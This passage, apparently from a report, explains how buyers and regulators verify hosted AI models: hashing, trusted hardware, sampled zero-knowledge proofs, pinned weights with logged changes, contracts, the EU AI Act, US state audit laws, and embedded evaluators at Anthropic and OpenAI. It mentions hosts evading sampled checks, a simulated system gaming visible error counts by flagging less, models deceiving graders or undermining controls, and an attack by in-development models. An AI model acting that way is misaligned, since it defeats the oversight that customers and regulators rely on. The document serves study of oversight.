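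The bank no longer has to rely on the developer's claim about which model is running, but it has to trust the manufacturer's keys and designs. Somebody also has to inspect the software inside the sealed area, because a program that loads the right weights could still pass some questions to another model. The developer has to agree to all this. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a less demanding arrangement in which the host records hashes of the model's internal activity, and the customer later uses trusted hardware to recalculate selected parts.

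### Proving the calculation

With a zero-knowledge proof, a host can show that an answer came from particular weights while keeping the weights secret. It first publishes a commitment, a string that ties the host to those weights, much like a hash. For each answer, it then produces a proof that anyone can check. The bank doesn't have to trust the host or the chip maker, but it does rely on sound cryptography and correct checking software.

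Full proofs still take a great deal of computation. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) puts the amount at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of the original calculation. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites a newer system whose proving time per chip is 71 to 93 times what an eight-chip server needs to process the prompt. Such systems also prove a whole-number version of the model, whose results can differ from those the servers produce with ordinary arithmetic, so an honest host may be unable to prove its own answer.

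Song's alternative leaves the servers as they are, records their calculations and proves only a random sample. If a share σ of the calculation is bad, the chance that k random checks all miss it is

(1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ at one half, the chance that 105 checks all miss is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. The odds are set this low because the design accounts for a host that might secretly try up to 2⁶⁴ times and submit only a proof that passes. The standard version runs 315 checks, 105 on each of three parts of the process.

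At that setting, a host could skip just under half the calculation for every answer and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, would corrupt much more than half of the calculation. Lowering the share a host could skip to 10% takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the work. Even with a less demanding setting than the standard one, a proof for a tiny model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on one graphics processor. The proof that this faster version keeps the weights secret is unfinished.

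Any scheme that checks only a sample of answers has to make the host commit to its records before the host learns which answers the customer will check. Otherwise, as *Committed SAE-Feature Traces* points out, the host could serve customers from a cheaper model and run the advertised one only when somebody asks for evidence.

### Pinning the model and logging the instructions

A bank can't freeze its assistant completely, because its policies and the law change. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, proposes a compromise for AI agents that help to assess loans. The weights stay fixed, and a hash identifies them. Only the instructions, the rules for using tools and the way the steps fit together may change. Each proposed change has to reduce errors on past cases without making more than 0.5% of the previously correct answers wrong. The system logs the change and its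 test result before the change takes effect. Each log entry contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can delete or reorder entries without being detected.

An inspector could then read what changed, why, and how the change performed in the test, which she couldn't do with a change to the weights.

Akhtyamov tested the approval rule in a simulation of compliance checks, where a program decided which cases to flag and the rules for flagging then changed. Reviewers saw every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they could see false alarms but not most missed cases. When the system accepted any change that reduced visible errors, 309 of the 550 changes it adopted made it less accurate. In 49 of 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged, usually because it had learned to flag less. With the approval rule, it accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes,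 and none increased errors on a separate set of past cases.

People still have to keep the test up to date. If the bank starts refunding two fees a year instead of one, the correct new instruction will fail a test marked against the old policy. In the simulation, a rule that used outdated answers rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the right one 470 times. With current answers, the same rule still blocked the right repair in half the runs with the largest structural change.

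The simulation used invented data and contained no language model, so it had no weights to pin. The separate past cases were also so similar to the test cases that finding no harmful changes was almost guaranteed. The results support the approval rule more strongly than they support the design as a whole.

The design also can't stop a developer from changing a hosted model while the bank's logged instructions stay the same. Akhtyamov recommends pinning versions and settings, saving tool results and regularly probing the model with fixed prompts. The bank could add Chauvin and colleagues' hourly check if the developer returns the probabilities. The bank's contract determines whether it can insist on any of these measures.

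None of these checks shows that the pinned model is safe or loyal. Suppose the March model secretly favoured one politician, and the auditor missed it because her tests never mentioned him. The hash would still match every morning, the chip would correctly report the audited weights, and a proof would confirm that those weights produced every answer, including the ones biased in his favour.

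## What contracts and laws can require

A developer can refuse to pin a version, return probabilities or admit an auditor unless a contract or a law requires it to. A customer has most of its bargaining power before it signs. Afterwards, it relies on the contract's terms and any rights the law gives it or its regulator.

### A hospital buys an assistant

Suppose an American hospital wants a hosted assistant that reads a patient's notes and drafts the discharge summary, including the list of medicines to take at home. If a draft leaves out a blood thinner and a tired doctor signs it, the patient could have a stroke. The hospital's lawyers ask the developer for nine promises.

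| Promise | Question it answers | What the hospital can verify | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Has anything changed since we approved it? | That notices arrive | That the developer announces every change |
| Version pinning | Will the same model answer tomorrow? | That its answers haven't shifted much | That the servers load the pinned file, unless trusted hardware reports it |
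| Right to test before an update | Is the new version safe for our patients? | Its errors on the hospital's past cases | That the version it tested is the one that goes live |
| Audit rights | Do the developer's records support its claims? | Whatever its auditor sees | That the records are complete |
| Access to logs | What did the assistant write about this patient? | Requests and replies, if it keeps its own copies | Which version and filters produced them |
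| Incident reports | Has this gone wrong elsewhere? | Faults its own staff found | That it hears about the others |
| Disclosure of system prompts | Who else is instructing the assistant? | The text it receives | That there is no other text |
| Deposit of weights with a third party | Could we carry on if the developer closed? | That the deposited file runs, if someone tests it | That the developer deposits later versions too |
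| Limits on remote shutdown | Can someone switch it off during a night shift? | Very little until it happens | Almost all of it |

A hospital's contract with an AI developer has to define what counts as a change. If the definition covers only new weights, the developer would not have to notify the hospital about a tighter filter that stops the assistant from listing opioid doses.

The right to test is probably the most useful of the nine, because the hospital's own pharmacists do the checking. As with the bank's refund answers, detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3% would take nearly 800 summaries from each version. At five minutes a summary, the pharmacists would need about 130 hours. They could manage that twice a year but not every fortnight, so the contract should also limit how often the developer can make the hospital switch versions. Without version pinning, the hospital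 could only complain about a bad result, because the developer could install the new version anyway.

A hospital needs incident reports from the developer because the developer may be the only party that knows three other hospitals have had the same trouble with blood thinners. HIPAA, the federal privacy law, requires a hospital to have a written contract with any company that handles patients' records on its behalf, and the company must report privacy breaches. A summary that omits a medicine is not a privacy breach, so the hospital has to negotiate separately for reports of such errors.

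In software escrow, a supplier deposits its code with an independent agent, who releases it to the buyer if the supplier goes bankrupt or abandons the product. To keep an AI assistant running, a hospital would need the model's weights, the software that serves them, the filters, a licence and expensive computers. The agent could test the deposit by running it and comparing its answers with those of the live service. A developer may still refuse escrow, because each deposit creates another copy that somebody could steal.

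A promise not to switch the model off is even weaker, because the developer will want exceptions for security emergencies and government orders. When the US government ordered restrictions on Claude Fable 5, users lost access the same day. The Department of War avoided that risk by running its copy of Claude on its own systems. A hospital that rents its model needs a second supplier or doctors who still write summaries themselves.

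The contract also needs a remedy for each broken promise. If the hospital finds that the developer has swapped versions without notice, it would ordinarily have to sue and prove a loss, which is difficult if no patient was harmed. A clause entitling the hospital to a refund of a month's fees and letting it end the contract without penalty would be much easier to use.

### What developers and federal buyers have settled for

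Developers' standard terms cover the first few rows of the table better than the rest. Dated model names offer some version pinning, and in 2025 Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Customers can log their own traffic. Standard terms generally don't let a customer inspect training records or deposit weights with an agent, and they usually let the developer suspend access for legal or security reasons. A very large buyer, such as the US government, can ask for more.

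The US government's current rules for buying language models come from *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). This is a memorandum to federal agencies from Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises agencies' spending. It carries out an executive order against "woke AI". Its two principles are that language models should be truthful and ideologically neutral. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its purchasing staff that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models. National security systems are exempt.

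An agency must ask every seller for four things: its acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. If the agency thinks it needs more, it may also ask about:

- system prompts, especially instructions for handling incomplete or contradictory information;
- the types of output that filters block;
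- the seller's own tests for bias, and how it ran them;
- changes that a reseller has made to the developer's model.

Buyers for Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals have to follow these rules. If one bought the discharge assistant, the truthfulness principle would arguably cover the omission of a blood thinner. The buyer could also request the system prompt. But Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making sellers disclose sensitive technical data such as weights. He suggests that they consider asking for updated documents when a seller adds features. The memorandum doesn't mention version pinning, weights in escrow or remote shutdown, and it gives agencies no right to send in an auditor.

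Many agencies buy models through resellers or as part of a larger product, and Vought concedes that what they can learn then depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate. A hospital that gets its assistant from its patient-records software supplier would be in the same position, and would need that supplier to obtain matching promises from the developer.

Under the memorandum, the agency should be able to end the contract for default if a model breaks the principles and the seller refuses to correct it. A seller who installs a patch and says it worked hasn't refused, even if the patch failed, and the memorandum sets no test for whether a patch worked. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the director extends it.

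### What the European Commission can demand

Three articles of the EU's AI Act give the European Commission powers that no hospital could negotiate in a contract. These powers apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the Commission has been able to use them since 2 August 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying.

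Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model directly if the documents about it aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and require access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. The experts would learn little from source code about why a model gives a particular answer, but "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include experiments on the weights.

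Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to meet its obligations, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may hold talks with the developer first. If the developer offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

These measures are worded as requests in the Act, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that gives misleading information or withholds access to its model. The Commission chooses its own experts and reads their findings first, so a developer can't try several experts and pick the most lenient.

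The Commission seems not to have published a decision under any of the three articles yet. It can ask for information without announcing it, so it may already have used Article 91. These powers would do little for a single hospital, because the duties behind them mainly concern documentation, copyright and systemic risk, and an assistant that sometimes omits a medicine would probably not fall under them. A recall would work on a hosted model but not on downloaded copies of an open-weight one.

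### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Most of the duties in its law, SB 315, apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). From 1 January 2028, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year.

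Under Illinois's AI safety law, the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

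Lawyers disagree about how much the auditor checks. Skadden says the auditor checks the developer's compliance with the Act's obligations and assesses its internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) says the audit covers only the section on safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans for dealing with catastrophic risks. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a framework must cover risk assessment, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models, among other things. If DLA Piper is right, the auditor might never check whether the developer reported its safety incidents on time.

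On either reading, the developer writes much of the standard. Suppose it promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. The auditor can check that the tests took place and that managers read the results, but the developer could keep its promise even if the tests were too easy. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* adds that the auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied", which leaves room for small failures.

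Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can bring a case. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is $600 million, or 200 times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation. Such a company may worry more about publicity than about the Illinois fine.

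Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and protects employees who report dangers (Nolan, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, 2025). The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires similar frameworks and incident reports, but does not protect whistleblowers. Illinois goes further than both. Large developers there must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to any employee who makes a report, and give their directors a quarterly summary. Employees could use the channel to report something an auditor would never think to request, although an employee who suspects the chief executive may prefer the state's hotline, which the law also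 allows.

California added two laws in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The office of Senator McNerney, SB 813's author, says the scheme is voluntary and begins on 1 January. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have created a state commission to write one set of standards for legal compliance and a higher set for best practice. The final law puts an existing agency in charge of the scheme.

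| Law | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor may see | Who reads the report | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission appoints any experts | The model, source code and the developer's documents | The Commission | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Records needed to judge compliance | Two state offices in full or redacted form; the public in redacted form | A fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
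| California SB 53 | No auditor | – | The public reads the framework; a state office gets incident reports | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it volunteers | Whatever it agrees to under the state's standards | Depends on those standards | No penalty for staying out |
| New York RAISE Act | No auditor | – | The public reads the framework; a state office gets incident reports | A fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

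States can also go to court without waiting for an audit. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at the company.

### The White House accord

The federal government has asked for audits without requiring them. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control:

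1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The fourth layer could matter if the suspect is the chief executive, because the auditor can report to the directors instead. How much it matters depends on how freely the directors can act against him.

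Under the AI Responsibility Accord, each company picks its own auditor. The accord sets no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls it a light approach, and Trump described it as self-policing.

The companies and the administration met on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" for their board committees to have met. Anthropic and OpenAI had already given some evaluators access when the White House announced these deadlines.

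### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices or systems for weeks or months while the company is still training and testing its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for this arrangement. Outsiders used to test the final version of a model shortly before release, but the Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was still developing, so a test of the finished product could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it evaluates AI systems and wants this kind of work, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

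In a small pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that staff accompanied both researchers on site. The researchers found several vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. They had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

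In September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication (The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

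Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

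Anthropic gives its other evaluators less than it gives METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier will offer more information than SecureBio gets and the same publication rights as METR. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review, so an evaluator has to earn the company's trust before it can criticise the company freely.

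On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests. Goodfire will study models as they train, work whose "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, ITPro reports. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are investigating whether models try to undermine their developer's controls and whether training encourages this. Apollo may explain publicly what it could not see.

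Altman had promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably make an employee hesitate to report a manager.

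OpenAI answers that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI cited the White House accord, whose terms are less demanding, and didn't mention the pledge. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, made the same criticism after the company fired him. He knew the earlier arrangements well, though his dismissal also gave him reasons to be angry.

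### What developers fear and what critics want

Developers worry most about security. An evaluator who sees how a company trains its models could later take a job with a rival. According to The Indian Express, the measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. But a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. If a model learned to deceive its graders because of an unusual reward, an evaluator can't explain the cause without describing the reward.

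The largest developers can more easily afford audits, which is presumably why Illinois requires them only for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The cost could be a bigger problem for their customers. If a thousand hospitals each used their own right to audit, the developer's engineers would answer the same questions a thousand times. It would be much cheaper to share one audit and have each hospital test its own prompts and records.

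Duties can also conflict. A hospital's privacy obligations limit what the developer of its AI system may show an evaluator, and Anthropic does not share any customer data with METR. US federal buyers may ask a seller to disclose any change it made to satisfy a government other than the US federal government. A developer that altered its model at the Commission's request might therefore have to defend the change to those buyers as ideologically neutral. Obeying both may still be possible, but the developer has a reason to keep its changes small.

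Critics object that developers choose the people who check them. Illinois forbids an auditor to have a financial interest in the developer, and Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially. Neither rule removes the pressure on an auditor who wants to be invited back. For example, Anthropic decides whether to keep working with METR, even though METR can publish its disagreements with the company.

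In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He contrasts them with bank examiners, who work in larger teams and follow procedures that regulators have refined over decades. Six people could still answer a narrow question well. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators should test specific safety claims by the developer. It also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when they decide what to build.

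A regulator could assign the auditor and bill the developer, which would stop a company from dropping an auditor it disliked. The Commission already chooses its own experts, and Illinois could have done the same. But qualified auditors would still be in short supply. One nonprofit, METR, has taken part in both the Hugging Face investigation and the summer pilot, and now has people inside Anthropic and OpenAI.
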